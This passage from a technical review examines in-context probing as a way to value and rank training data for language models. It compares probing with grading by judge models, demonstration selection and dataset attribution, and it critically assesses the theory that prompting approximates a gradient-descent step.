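The number of targets also affects how precisely the score ranks examples. With 100 targets, the score can take only 101 values, so more than 500 Alpaca examples share each value on average. These ties make a cut-off such as "the top 1,000" partly arbitrary. Choosing targets at random also adds sampling error. If an example truly helps with 80% of such tasks, its score has a standard error of 0.04 with 100 targets and about 0.013 with 1,000. Li and colleagues used 0.8 and 0.85 as separate thresholds,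 and 100 random targets are barely enough to distinguish them.

In *Small Language Model as Data Prospector for Large Language Model*, Ni, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that random targets will include some bad answers. This is a fair complaint, since an example gets the same credit for making a wrong answer more likely as for making a right one more likely. They instead score all of Alpaca with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response. They keep the 20 best examples as targets and add 80 more from the rest of the top 10,000, each as different as possible from those already chosen. The targets then depend on the reward model's scores as well as on what the tasks require.

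Song and colleagues drop the fixed target set. For each record in a dataset, they find the 15 others with the most similar prompts and test how each one changes the likelihood of the record's answer. An example's score comes only from the records that have it among their 15 neighbours. The score measures how well the example agrees with those records, and a strongly negative score suggests that its label conflicts with theirs. Unlike Nuggets, this method isn't designed to find examples that help with many kinds of task.

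### What the scores look like

With 1,000 random targets and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 42,460 of Alpaca's 52,002 examples scored above 0.5, 7,525 above 0.8, and 619 above 0.85. The lowest-scoring examples were broken. A request for a timeline of artificial intelligence with an empty response scored 0.046, and a request for a pictogram, answered with a bracketed description of a picture, scored 0.193. A fluent description of the Grand Canyon scored 0.859.

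More than four-fifths of the examples help with most targets, so 0.5 is not a neutral point. This is probably because almost any well-formed example shows the model what an instruction and its response look like, which makes the next response easier to predict. That benefit is weak evidence of what the particular example would teach the model in training.

Li and colleagues suggest that the score can serve as an absolute measure of data quality. They cite Alpaca-GPT4, which pairs Alpaca's questions with answers from the stronger GPT-4. With 100 clustered targets for each dataset, 25,100 Alpaca-GPT4 examples scored above 0.8, compared with 5,419 Alpaca examples. But they drew each dataset's targets from the dataset itself, so the targets differed as well as the examples. Changing the scoring model changes these counts about as much. On the same Alpaca data, 10,409 examples scored above 0.8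 with LLaMA2 and 36,068 with Mistral, a model of the same size. The scores can rank examples for one model and one target set, but a score of 0.8 means little outside that setting.

The ranking itself varies less across models, and small models recover a good part of a large model's ranking. Ni and colleagues scored Alpaca with LLaMA2 and with two much smaller models, then compared the top 30% from each. LLaMA2's selection had a 70% overlap with that of a 350-million-parameter model and a 65% overlap with that of a 125-million-parameter one. Unrelated rankings would overlap by about 30%.

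### Computation

Scoring Alpaca against 1,000 targets takes 1,000 zero-shot evaluations and 52,002,000 one-shot evaluations. Ni and colleagues give a total of 52,054,002 because they count a zero-shot evaluation for every training example, which the method doesn't need. In the next sentence, they give the total as 104 million. With 100 targets, scoring takes about 5.2 million evaluations.

Jiao and colleagues scored the Alpaca dataset with the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1b, and report that probing took 10 GPU-hours and the gradient inner product took 90. Probing's advantage here depends on how they computed the gradients. Probing needs an evaluation for every pair of a training example and a target, while the inner product needs only one gradient for each training example and each target, and a gradient takes about as much computation as three evaluations. With 100 targets, the inner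 product therefore needs far less computation than probing, provided that comparing the gradients takes little.

Gradient-based rankings take little compute when the gradients are compressed. At the speed Liu and colleagues measured for a 3-billion-parameter model, ranking Alpaca would take less than five minutes on their four GPUs. Those GPUs are faster than most, and compression loses some accuracy, but probing clearly doesn't give a ninefold saving in general.

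Probing can still use less compute than gradient methods if it compares each example with only a few targets. Song and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter model to score 160,800 preference pairs in 9.7 GPU-hours, with 16 evaluations per pair. A three-checkpoint version of TracIn took 100.5 GPU-hours.

### Template, length and context window

A prompt needs a template, the fixed wording and punctuation that separate one question and answer from the next. The published formulas also differ in the order of the parts. Li and colleagues place the training example before the target question, while Ni and colleagues' formula places it between the target question and its answer. The latter is probably a slip, but anyone who followed it literally would compute a different score.

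The worked example shows how a template could change a ranking. Suppose a worse separator lowers every one-shot score by 0.15 and leaves the zero-shot scores unchanged. With z₁ in the prompt, no target now beats its zero-shot score, so z₁'s score falls from 0.75 to 0. With z₂, target 1 still beats its zero-shot score, so z₂ scores 0.25 and now ranks first. The order by mean gain stays the same because both means fall by 0.15. A real template would affect some prompts more than others, which could change that order too.

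Earlier work on few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains several worked examples, gives good reason to expect such effects. Chang and Jia (2023), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, cite findings that accuracy depends heavily on which examples the prompt includes and their order, and that small format changes also matter. These findings concern task accuracy, so we can't infer from them how much a probing ranking would change. A sensible precaution is to compute the ranking with two or three templates and check that the top-ranked examples stay much the same.

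The training example and the target also have to fit together in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, which is 2,048 tokens for LLaMA. Instruction examples rarely come near this limit, but books and long web pages exceed it, so ranking pretraining data requires cutting documents into pieces and scoring each one. Jiao and colleagues used pieces of 256 tokens. A long piece may also score well because it gives the model more words and phrases to reuse, regardless of what the model would learn from training on it.

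### Asking a model to grade the data

A much more obvious way to rank examples by prompting is to ask a capable model how good each one is. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT each Alpaca instruction and response and asked it to rate the response's accuracy from 0 to 5, then explain the rating. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. Lowering the threshold to 4 would have kept about 39,000, so the scores do little to separate the roughly 30,000 examples between the two thresholds.

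Comparing texts in pairs gives a finer ranking than grading each one separately. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-3.5 two texts at a time and had it compare them on educational value, factual content, polish of style, and the expertise a reader would need. To test this method, they ranked ten documents by style themselves. The model's pairwise choices agreed with their ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.79, against 0.61 when it graded each document separately.

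They then collected judgements on 250,000 pairs for each question and turned them into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that the judge prefers B to A = 1 / (1 + e^−(rating of B − rating of A))

If B's rating is one point higher than A's, the judge should prefer B 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, 88% of the time. Wettig and colleagues trained a small model to predict these ratings from the text alone, so that they could rate 260 billion tokens without running GPT-3.5 on every document.

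A grade of this kind is the judge's opinion of a text. It involves no target and doesn't depend on the model to be trained. Li and colleagues criticize AlpaGasus for ignoring the model, since it would give an example the same grade whether or not the model had already learned its content. AlpaGasus and QuRating both test whether training on highly rated data gives better models, but the grade doesn't estimate the effect of training on an example. Jiao and colleagues use "in-context probing" broadly enough to include QuRating. However, their argument that prompting imitates a gradient step can't explain why grading works, because it concerns how an example changes the likelihood of some other answer.

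### Finding good demonstrations

A demonstration is a worked example that someone puts in a prompt to improve the model's answers. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, measure the value of a demonstration by building many prompts from random sets of examples and recording the accuracy of each prompt on a validation set:

in-context influence of z = (mean accuracy of prompts that contain z) − (mean accuracy of prompts that don't)

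Each task had 400 candidates, which each appeared in at least 30 prompts on average. The name fits because this is a kind of leave-one-out effect, with prompting in place of training. Chang and Jia use only the first of the two means. If every example appears in the same number of prompts, this ranks the examples in the same order, because the overall mean is fixed and one mean can rise only if the other falls.

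Chang and Jia's second method fits a linear model that predicts how strongly the language model will favour the right answer to each validation question, given the examples in the prompt and their positions. Each example has a weight for every combination of question and position. They found that counting the positive weights worked better than averaging them. This gives some support to counting in the probing score too, although they tested how well the selected examples worked in prompts.

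Both papers also ranked demonstrations by testing each one alone, which is close to what the probing score does. In Chang and Jia's experiments with GPT-J, prompts drawn from the whole pool averaged 65.2% accuracy over five tasks. Prompts drawn from the examples that did best alone averaged 67.0%, and those drawn from the examples that did best alongside others averaged 72.4%. Nguyen and Wong ranked seven methods across their models and tasks, where 1 is the best possible average rank. For finding good demonstrations, testing each one alone had an average rank of 4.24, barely better than random choice at 4.37. For finding bad ones, it had an average rank of 2.96, compared with 4.94 for random choice and 2.90 for their own method. Testing examples alone may therefore work better for discarding bad data than for choosing the best data.

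Song and colleagues' results are more favourable to one-at-a-time scores. For 200 targets, they compared how these scores ranked each target's 15 neighbours with an estimate of the neighbours' Shapley values, treating examples in a prompt as the "players". The average Spearman correlation was 0.66, but two halves of the Shapley estimate correlated at only 0.73, which left little room for a higher correlation. The results may differ from those of the earlier papers because Song and colleagues measured likelihood, which registers small changes that accuracy misses, and compared similar examples on one target at a time.

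None of these numbers measures how an example affects training. In one experiment, Chang and Jia paired each question with every possible label and let their method choose the best demonstrations. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, half of the examples it chose had the wrong label. Correcting those labels lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points on one model and 0.4 on another. A demonstration can apparently help by showing what kind of task it is, even when its answer is false, but few people would train on false answers for that reason.

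### Estimating the contribution of a whole dataset

In *Fast Training Dataset Attribution via In-Context Learning*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) try to estimate how much a model's past training on each of several datasets contributed to its answers. A dataset is too large for a prompt, so for each question they retrieve the most relevant passages from it and compare the model's answer with and without them.

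Fotouhi and colleagues' first method assumes that passages from a dataset the model has already learned from will change its answer very little. The probing score, by contrast, favours examples that produce a large improvement. The two are compatible, because a model may gain little from an example it has already learned. But an irrelevant passage also leaves the answer unchanged, so the first method can't distinguish irrelevance from prior training. Fotouhi and colleagues also apply their assumption inconsistently. They took large changes in the Bloomz model's answers after it was given BoolQ passages as evidence that BoolQ contributed to its output, but when the same passages hardly changed GPT-4's answers, they concluded that GPT-4 had seen similar data before.

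Their second method treats the model's answer probabilities as a weighted mixture of one component for general knowledge and one for each dataset, and takes the weights as the contributions. The method assumes that giving the model passages from a dataset shifts all the weight outside general knowledge onto that dataset's component. With K datasets, each question yields K + 1 measured probabilities, one without passages and one with passages from each dataset, but it also adds K + 1 unknown component probabilities. Because the shared weights are also unknown, adding questions never produces a unique solution. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that many solutions exist without extra assumptions, and they choose among them by favouring equal contributions and component probabilities near one half.

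They tested both methods on BoolQ questions, using BoolQ's own passages and five collections of Wikipedia text on subjects such as chemistry and law. Both methods attributed the largest contribution to BoolQ for all four models. One would expect this result even if the methods only detected which passages were relevant to the questions. They leave a proper test, using models with known training data, for future work.

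### What access each method needs

| Method | What it measures | Claim about training? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context probing score | Share of known answers that an example makes more likely | Yes, about the effect of training on it | Likelihoods of answers the user supplies |
| Grading (Chen and colleagues; Wettig and colleagues) | A judge model's opinion of a text | Not in itself | Text from the judge model |
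| Demonstration value (Nguyen and Wong; Chang and Jia) | Effect of an example on few-shot accuracy | No | Answers, or likelihoods of the answer options |
| Dataset contribution (Fotouhi and colleagues) | Effect of a dataset's passages on the model's answers | Yes, about past training | Answers or their probabilities |

Jiao and colleagues write that probing can work through API calls, the requests programs send to an online model, which makes it ideal for models whose parameters are secret. Their experiments used Pythia-1b and Llama-3.2-3B, for which they had the parameters. With an online model, probing works only if the service returns the likelihood of text that the user supplies. Likelihoods for the model's own output are not enough, because the score depends on a fixed answer that the model might never produce. If a service lists the few most likely next tokens, a user can feed in the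 known answer one token at a time and look up the next one, but this fails if any token is missing from the list.

If a service doesn't supply these likelihoods, a user can score the examples with an open model. The ranking is then the open model's, and going by Ni and colleagues' comparison, it may differ quite a lot from the closed model's. The user could also compute the open model's gradients, since its parameters are available.

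## Why reading an example might act like training on it

Researchers call the improvement that a model gets from examples in its prompt "in-context learning". Li and colleagues hypothesize that prompting with an example acts much like training on it. The main argument for this concerns attention, the part of a transformer that carries information from one token to another. In a simplified attention layer, putting an example in the prompt has the same effect as adding a certain matrix to the layer's weights, and a step of gradient descent adds a matrix of the same form. The implicit gradient descent hypothesis is that the two matrices also have similar effects.

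### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. In an attention layer, three matrices of parameters convert each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update the last token of a target question, the layer does the following:

1. It takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far, including those in the prompt example.
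2. It turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The softmax function does this by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total.
3. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

Queries and keys therefore determine how much each token contributes, and values determine what it contributes. Each layer has several heads that run this calculation in parallel, each with its own matrices.

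Because the softmax weights must add up to 1, adding a token changes the weights of all the others. Two tokens with scores of 1 and 0 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Adding a third token with a score of 1 lowers those weights to 0.42 and 0.16. So an example in the prompt adds its own contribution and also changes the contributions of the target's tokens, and the two effects are hard to separate.

### Splitting the output in two

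In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) removed the softmax and a scaling constant from attention and used the query-key dot products as weights, a simplification called linear attention. Each token then contributes v(k · q), where q is the query and k and v are the token's key and value, and no token affects another's weight.

The same contribution equals the outer product of v and k multiplied by the query q. The outer product, written vkᵀ, is the matrix whose entry in row r and column c is the r-th entry of v times the c-th entry of k. For example, if k = (1, 2), v = (3, 1) and q = (2, 1), the dot product k · q is 4, so the token contributes 4 × (3, 1) = (12, 4). The outer product has rows (3, 6) and (1, 2), and multiplying it by q also gives (12, 4).

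Let W be the sum of the outer products for the target's tokens, and ΔW the sum for the prompt example's tokens. Then:

output = Wq + ΔWq = (W + ΔW)q

Without the example, the output would be Wq. The example therefore has exactly the effect of adding ΔW to W.

However, W is computed from the tokens of the target question, so it differs for each target, unlike the model's stored weight matrices. W is also independent of the example only in the first layer. In later layers, the vectors of the target's tokens already carry information from the example. Real language models also keep the softmax, so the equation is an approximation even in the first layer.

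### The same form in gradient descent

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix. Its gradient on a training input x₁ has the product form that K-FAC uses, so a step of gradient descent adds e₁x₁ᵀ to the weights. Here e₁ is the error signal, the gradient at the layer's output multiplied by minus the learning rate. After T such steps from initial weights W₀, the layer's output for a new input x is:

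W₀x + e₁(x₁ · x) + … + e_T(x_T · x)

This is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values, and the new input as the query. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, prove that the two forms are equivalent for any linear layer trained by gradient descent, and trace the result to work on simpler models in the 1960s. They use the equivalence for a kind of data attribution in small networks, by checking which training inputs have the largest dot products with a test input. If a test input is at right angles to every training input, training doesn't change the layer's output for it.

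Dai and colleagues apply the equivalence in the other direction. Since ΔW is also a sum of outer products, they treat the values of the prompt example's tokens as "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

This step is only an analogy, because any matrix G is a gradient step on some loss. One such loss is the sum of the products of matching entries of G and the weights, divided by minus the learning rate. Its gradient is −G divided by the learning rate, so one step adds exactly G. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about its own gradient-descent formula. The algebra doesn't settle the interesting question of which loss ΔW reduces.

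ΔW would be a training step on the language-modelling loss only if the values acted as that loss's error signals, which depend on how wrong the prediction was. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.25 in training, the gradient for that token's raw score at the output is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. If the model already gives it 0.99, the gradient is only −0.01, and training on the example changes very little. An attention value is a fixed matrix times the token's current vector, and this formula doesn't compare a prediction with an answer. In a deep model, the vector for "Canberra" could carry the result of such a comparison from earlier layers, but Dai and colleagues don't show that it does.

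### A case where the values are errors

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, chose weights for a linear attention layer that make its values into error signals. Their task is linear regression. The prompt contains pairs of numbers that follow an unknown linear rule, then a new input x', and the layer has to predict the matching output.

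In one dimension, the rule is y = wx, and the loss on a pair is ½(wx − y)². Each token holds x and y. The key and query matrices keep x and discard y, while the value matrix computes w₀x − y, the error that an initial weight w₀ would make. The layer multiplies the result by the learning rate and divides by the number of pairs. This equals the change that one gradient step would make to the prediction for x', except for the sign, which a later matrix can flip.

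Suppose the prompt has one demonstration, x = 2 and y = 4, with an initial weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is (0 × 2 − 4) × 2 = −8, so one step changes the weight from 0 to 0.8. For x' = 3, the prediction becomes 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. In the attention layer, the key is 2, the query is 3, and the value is 4, which is the error of −4 with its sign changed. The output is 0.1 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 2.4, the same as the prediction after the gradient step.

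With an initial weight of 1, the error is 1 × 2 − 4 = −2. The gradient is then −4, the weight becomes 1.4, and the prediction for x' is 4.2. The layer starts from the old prediction of 3 and adds 0.1 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 1.2, which also gives 4.2. The value is now 2, although y is still 4, because the value is y minus the initial prediction for x.

The construction is exact, but its gradient differs from the one influence functions use. The weight of 0.8 belongs to a tiny regression model that exists only implicitly in the layer's calculation. None of the transformer's own parameters has that value or changes. Influence functions use the gradient of the language-modelling loss with respect to those parameters. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) stress this difference in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, because researchers use the term "gradient descent" for both.

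### What trained attention layers learn

To see whether training would find weights like the hand-chosen ones, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of random regression problems, each with ten pairs in the prompt and inputs of ten numbers. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent and made almost identical predictions, even when the inputs were on a different scale from those in training. Weights halfway between the trained and hand-chosen ones worked equally well, so training seems to have found essentially the same solution.

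Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, explain why. They assume that the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, and prove that one linear attention layer reaches its lowest possible loss by taking a single gradient step on squared error, starting from zero. The layer's prediction is then the learning rate times the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ · x'), as in the worked example. One step is optimal only among the algorithms the layer can carry out. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, would predict better, but it needs a matrix inverse that the layer can't compute. The proof also covers many non-linear rules for y, where the best the layer can do is still one step of linear regression. This suggests that the result comes from the layer's limits as much as from the task.

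When the inputs are correlated or on different scales, the optimum is a preconditioned step, in which a matrix first multiplies the gradient. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reached similar results independently and also studied deeper models. According to Mahankali and colleagues, it proved that two layers of a restricted kind do best by taking two preconditioned steps. For more layers, it showed only that weights implementing one such step per layer can bring the gradient of the training loss arbitrarily close to zero. Training could therefore settle there, though better weights may exist.

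In that last result, the preconditioner is the inverse of the inputs' covariance. For linear regression with inputs that average zero, the covariance is also the Hessian of the average squared loss, so the preconditioner plays the same role as H⁻¹ in an influence function. If language models learned something similar, prompting might be closer to the full influence function than to the plain inner product.

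Language models also differ from these layers because their tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, a restriction called causal masking. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that the construction then becomes online gradient descent with steps that don't shrink. This algorithm processes examples one at a time and need not converge to the best solution. The problem grows with the number of examples in the prompt, so it matters less for probing, which uses only one.

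*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends the analogy to reinforcement learning, using prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts at a task and their scores. Kaneko and Baldwin construct attention weights that imitate REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They say the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In real language models, they found that attention weights correlate strongly with the scores and that outputs shift towards high-scoring attempts. This is weak evidence for REINFORCE in particular, because a model that simply imitated high-scoring attempts would behave the same way.

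The theorems show that attention can carry out gradient descent on a small regression problem, and that training only on such problems can produce this behaviour. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that language models learn from ordinary text, which isn't a series of regression problems. Pretraining may therefore never produce suitable weights, even if they exist.

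### Tests on pretrained language models

Dai and colleagues tested their hypothesis by comparing prompting with fine-tuning in several ways, using two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six text-classification datasets. They put up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt, then fine-tuned each model on the same demonstrations, once each and in the same order. Fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices.

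The first was to take the questions that a model got wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning, and count how many it also got right with the prompt. On average, the prompt fixed 86% of these for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. But prompting was much more accurate than fine-tuning overall, averaging about 76% on both models, so it would have fixed many of the same questions even if the two methods worked in unrelated ways. On SST2, a set of film reviews, the smaller model with the prompt got 91.8% of these questions right, and 92.7% of all questions. The questions counted are probably harder than average, so there may be some real overlap, but much less than 86% suggests.

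They also measured how each method changed the output of every attention layer and computed the cosine similarity between the two changes. The similarity averaged 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, compared with about zero for random changes.

Deutch and colleagues found a flaw in this measure. Dai and colleagues rescaled the outputs to the same length before subtracting the original output, which leaves part of the original in both differences and makes them look alike. With this rescaling, two unrelated random changes, each about 1.7 times as long as the original output, have an expected score of 0.25. Removing the rescaling lowered the smaller model's average score from 0.19 to 0.10.

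Deutch and colleagues then repeated the comparison on a model with random parameters, which has no in-context learning ability. Across five datasets, the corrected similarity averaged about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model, so it is not evidence that training taught the model to perform gradient descent. They also compared changes in attention weights, where the similarity averaged 0.22 for the trained model and 0.15 for the untrained one. Training may account for a small part of that similarity, which makes these results more mixed than their summary suggests.

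Prompting also differs from fine-tuning in that each layer depends only on the layers below it when a model processes a prompt, while a layer's gradient in fine-tuning depends on the layers above it too. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent without the dependence on higher layers, in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next token and learns only from that. Its updates were somewhat closer to the effects of prompting, with similarity rising from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention weights. These numbers are still low, and the new version also made larger updates, which may explain part of the improvement.

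Shen and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B, partly by testing how much the order of the examples matters. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradients of all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference, whereas prompting is known to be sensitive to order. When they put eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, the output probabilities varied much more with prompting than with fine-tuning. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent also depends on order if it takes the examples one at a time, but Shen and colleagues had tested two such methods, including Adam, and prompting was more sensitive than either. This counts against an exact equivalence between prompting and gradient descent for prompts with several examples, but it has little bearing on the probing score, because a single example has no order.

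Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most likely next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning. The two lists had fewer tokens in common than the lists from prompts with the same examples in two different orders. However, they fine-tuned for 200 passes over at most eight examples, and the models often overfitted. Models fine-tuned with different settings also shared few top tokens with one another. The experiment therefore shows that prompting differs from extended fine-tuning on a tiny dataset, but a single small gradient step might still have an effect similar to prompting.

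Their argument from sparsity is less convincing. They point out that in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in von Oswald and colleagues' key and query matrices would be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But the zeros come from storing x and y in separate parts of each token's vector. A model that mixed x and y throughout the vector could do the same calculation with hardly any zeros.

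### Other explanations of in-context learning

Xie and colleagues proposed one rival account, in which in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. In this account, a model learns many tasks in pretraining and uses the prompt to work out which one applies. Suppose a prompt says "Australia: Canberra" and then "Canada:". The model might initially give equal odds to two tasks, naming the capital and naming the largest city. Say the first task gives each capital a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. Without the example, the probability of "Ottawa" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The Australian example is nine times as likely under the first task, so the odds become 9 to 1 and the probability of "Ottawa" rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

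The example helps a good deal here without teaching the model a new fact. Training on it could teach the model the capital of Australia, if the model didn't already know it. The Bayesian account also fits Chang and Jia's finding that demonstrations with wrong labels can help, since the demonstrations still identify the task.

Another explanation involves induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. If the prompt has already paired "Australia" with "Canberra", an induction head makes "Canberra" more likely the next time "Australia" appears. This mechanism favours examples that share words with the target, regardless of what the model would learn by training on them.

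These accounts may be compatible with gradient descent. In Mahankali and colleagues' regression problems, ridge regression is the Bayesian answer, and the single gradient step is the closest that one linear attention layer can get to it. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of in-context gradient descent. For example, suppose every token has its own vector, orthogonal to all the others, and a linear model is trained from zero to predict each token from the one before. After one gradient step on "Australia" followed by "Canberra", the model, like an induction head, responds to "Australia" with a multiple of the vector for "Canberra", and to any other token with zero. So even clear evidence of copying wouldn't rule out implicit gradient descent, but it would make the hypothesis much less informative about what training on an example does to the whole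 model.

### Turning a prompt into a change of weights

More recent work drops linear attention and proves exact equivalences between a prompt and a change of weights. Dherin and colleagues look at the multilayer perceptron that follows each attention layer. It begins by multiplying the attention output by a matrix W. Let a be the attention output for a token without the prompt example, and a' the output with it. The example then has exactly the same effect as adding this matrix to W:

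ΔW = W(a' − a)aᵀ / (a · a)

This works because aᵀa cancels the denominator, so (W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a' − a) = Wa'. The formula holds without any assumption about the softmax. Dherin and colleagues prove that ΔW is the smallest change to W that gives this result, and they extend the formula to models with many layers.

The formula is easy to check when W, a and a' are single numbers. If W is 3 and the example changes the attention output from 2 to 5, the formula gives ΔW = 3 × 3 × 2 / 4 = 4.5. The new weight of 7.5 times the old attention output of 2 is 15, the same as 3 × 5. The required change depends on the target. If the same example changes the attention output from 1 to 1.5 for another target, the required change is 3 × 0.5 × 1 / 1 = 1.5, and the new weight is 4.5. Using the first target's weight for this target would give 7.5 × 1 = 7.5 instead of the correct 4.5 × 1 = 4.5.

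Each target, and even each token, therefore needs its own change of weights, whereas a training step makes one change that applies to every target. The equivalence also holds for any prompt, even one of random words, and for any parameters, including those of an untrained model. So it doesn't show whether the model learns from its prompt, and Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for gradient descent follows from the algebra.

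Their experiments provide some evidence of learning. They trained a transformer on linear regression, then compared these weight changes with those from fine-tuning the same multilayer perceptrons on the examples in the prompt. The two sets of changes pointed in similar directions and reduced the error at a similar rate. In a second experiment, they combined the changes for up to 100 targets into one fixed change, which worked almost as well as the prompt on new targets. But both experiments used models trained only on regression, where earlier work gave good reason to expect something like gradient descent.

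*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to the designs that current language models use, and tested it on Gemma 3 and Falcon models. With the new weights and no prompt, the models gave almost the same next-token probabilities as the originals did with the prompt. The method also worked on a test prompt that contained no examples to learn from, which asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot.

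Goldwaser and colleagues' procedure first runs the original model with the prompt, records the output of every layer, and then solves for weights that reproduce those outputs. It repeats this for every new token. Infinitely many weight changes would work, and the researchers choose among them partly for simplicity. This proves that real transformers can express the effect of a prompt as a change of weights, but not that the gradient of any training loss would produce that change.

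### Where prompting and fine-tuning generalise differently

If reading an example were equivalent to training on it, both should help with the same new questions. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash with invented facts that the model couldn't have seen in pretraining. One dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of the film "A Journey Through Time". The test reversed some of these statements by giving the description and asking the model to pick the right name from four.

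With the dataset in its prompt, the model got nearly all the reversed questions right. After fine-tuning on the same data, it got almost none right, fewer than the 25% it would get by guessing. The fine-tuned model always chose a name that had come after a description in its training data, whatever the question. So a statement about Daphne Barrington can make a reversed answer much more likely when it is in the prompt, but not when the model is fine-tuned on it.

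The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller in other tests. Prompting had only a moderate advantage on reversed comparisons between nonsense words. In a larger set of related facts, fine-tuning by itself did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts in the set supported the reversed statements. Lampinen and colleagues also largely closed the gap by having a model write rephrasings of the data and inferences from it, then adding these to the fine-tuning set. Their experiments show that the two kinds of learning can give opposite results on the same facts. But they used whole datasets, or an eighth of the larger ones, and hundreds of training steps, so they don't directly measure what one step on one example would do.

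Prompting doesn't always generalise better than fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two on formal languages, which are artificial sets of strings that follow fixed grammar rules. Fine-tuning was better at recognising new strings from the same distribution as the examples, and the two were equally good on strings from a different distribution. Prompting was also more sensitive to the choice of tokens, even when the grammar stayed the same. The two methods generalised similarly at first, but less so as more examples improved their performance. They may therefore resemble each other when there is little data, as in the probing score, which uses one example at a time.

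## The argument from prompting to influence, and how well each link holds

If reading an example works like training on it, the probing score should rank training examples much as gradients do. Jiao, Gao and Xiong made this argument in a July 2024 preprint, *In-Context Probing Approximates Influence Function for Data Valuation*, and tested it with one model on one dataset. In April 2025, they and a fourth author published a longer version, *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

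The published paper and its new title claim less than the preprint did. The preprint claimed that probing approximates influence functions for selecting training data. The published version claims only that probing can stand in for gradient methods when the training data and the targets are similar. In experiments run between the two versions, the agreement nearly vanished on each of three other kinds of training data.

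The published version weakens the preprint's central assumption. The preprint states as a proposition that a target's answer gets about the same log-likelihood whether the model reads a training example in the prompt or takes a training step on it. The published version presents this as a hypothesis and assumes only that the two log-likelihoods are proportional.

### Three scores and two links

The argument links three scores for a training example z and a target z': the probing gain (the one-shot score minus the zero-shot score), the one-step training score, and the gradient inner product.

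A Taylor expansion proves the link between the one-step score and the inner product when the learning rate is small. The link between probing and the one-step score is unproven. It rests on the implicit gradient descent hypothesis, and the algebra behind that hypothesis doesn't establish which loss the implied update would reduce.

The preprint's version of the unproven link can't hold in general. Halving the learning rate roughly halves the one-step score but doesn't change the probing gain, because prompting has no learning rate. The two could therefore be equal for at most one learning rate.

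The published version assumes that

one-shot score = c × (log-likelihood after the training step)

for some positive constant c. For a single target, this preserves the order of the training examples, because multiplying by a positive number can't change which of two scores is higher. But it doesn't preserve the sign of the gain. Suppose c is 0.9, the zero-shot score is −2.0, and a training step on z lowers the log-likelihood to −2.1. The one-shot score is then 0.9 × −2.1 = −1.89, which is higher than −2.0. Training on z does harm, yet the probing score counts z as helpful.

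Rearranging the assumption shows where the error comes from:

probing gain = c × (one-step score) − (1 − c) × (zero-shot score)

Log-likelihoods are negative, so if c is below 1, the last term adds the same positive amount to every example's score, here 0.2. An example then gets a positive score unless its training step pushes the log-likelihood below −2.22. If c is above 1, the last term lowers every score, and some helpful examples look harmful.

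The counted score depends entirely on these signs, so it can put examples in the wrong order even if one constant holds for every target. Take two targets that both have zero-shot scores of −2.0, with c = 0.9 again:

| Training example | After a step on it (targets 1, 2) | Share improved by training | One-shot scores (targets 1, 2) | Probing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0, −2.3 | 50% | −0.90, −2.07 | 50% |
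| B | −2.1, −2.1 | 0% | −1.89, −1.89 | 100% |

Probing ranks B first, although training on B makes both answers less likely.

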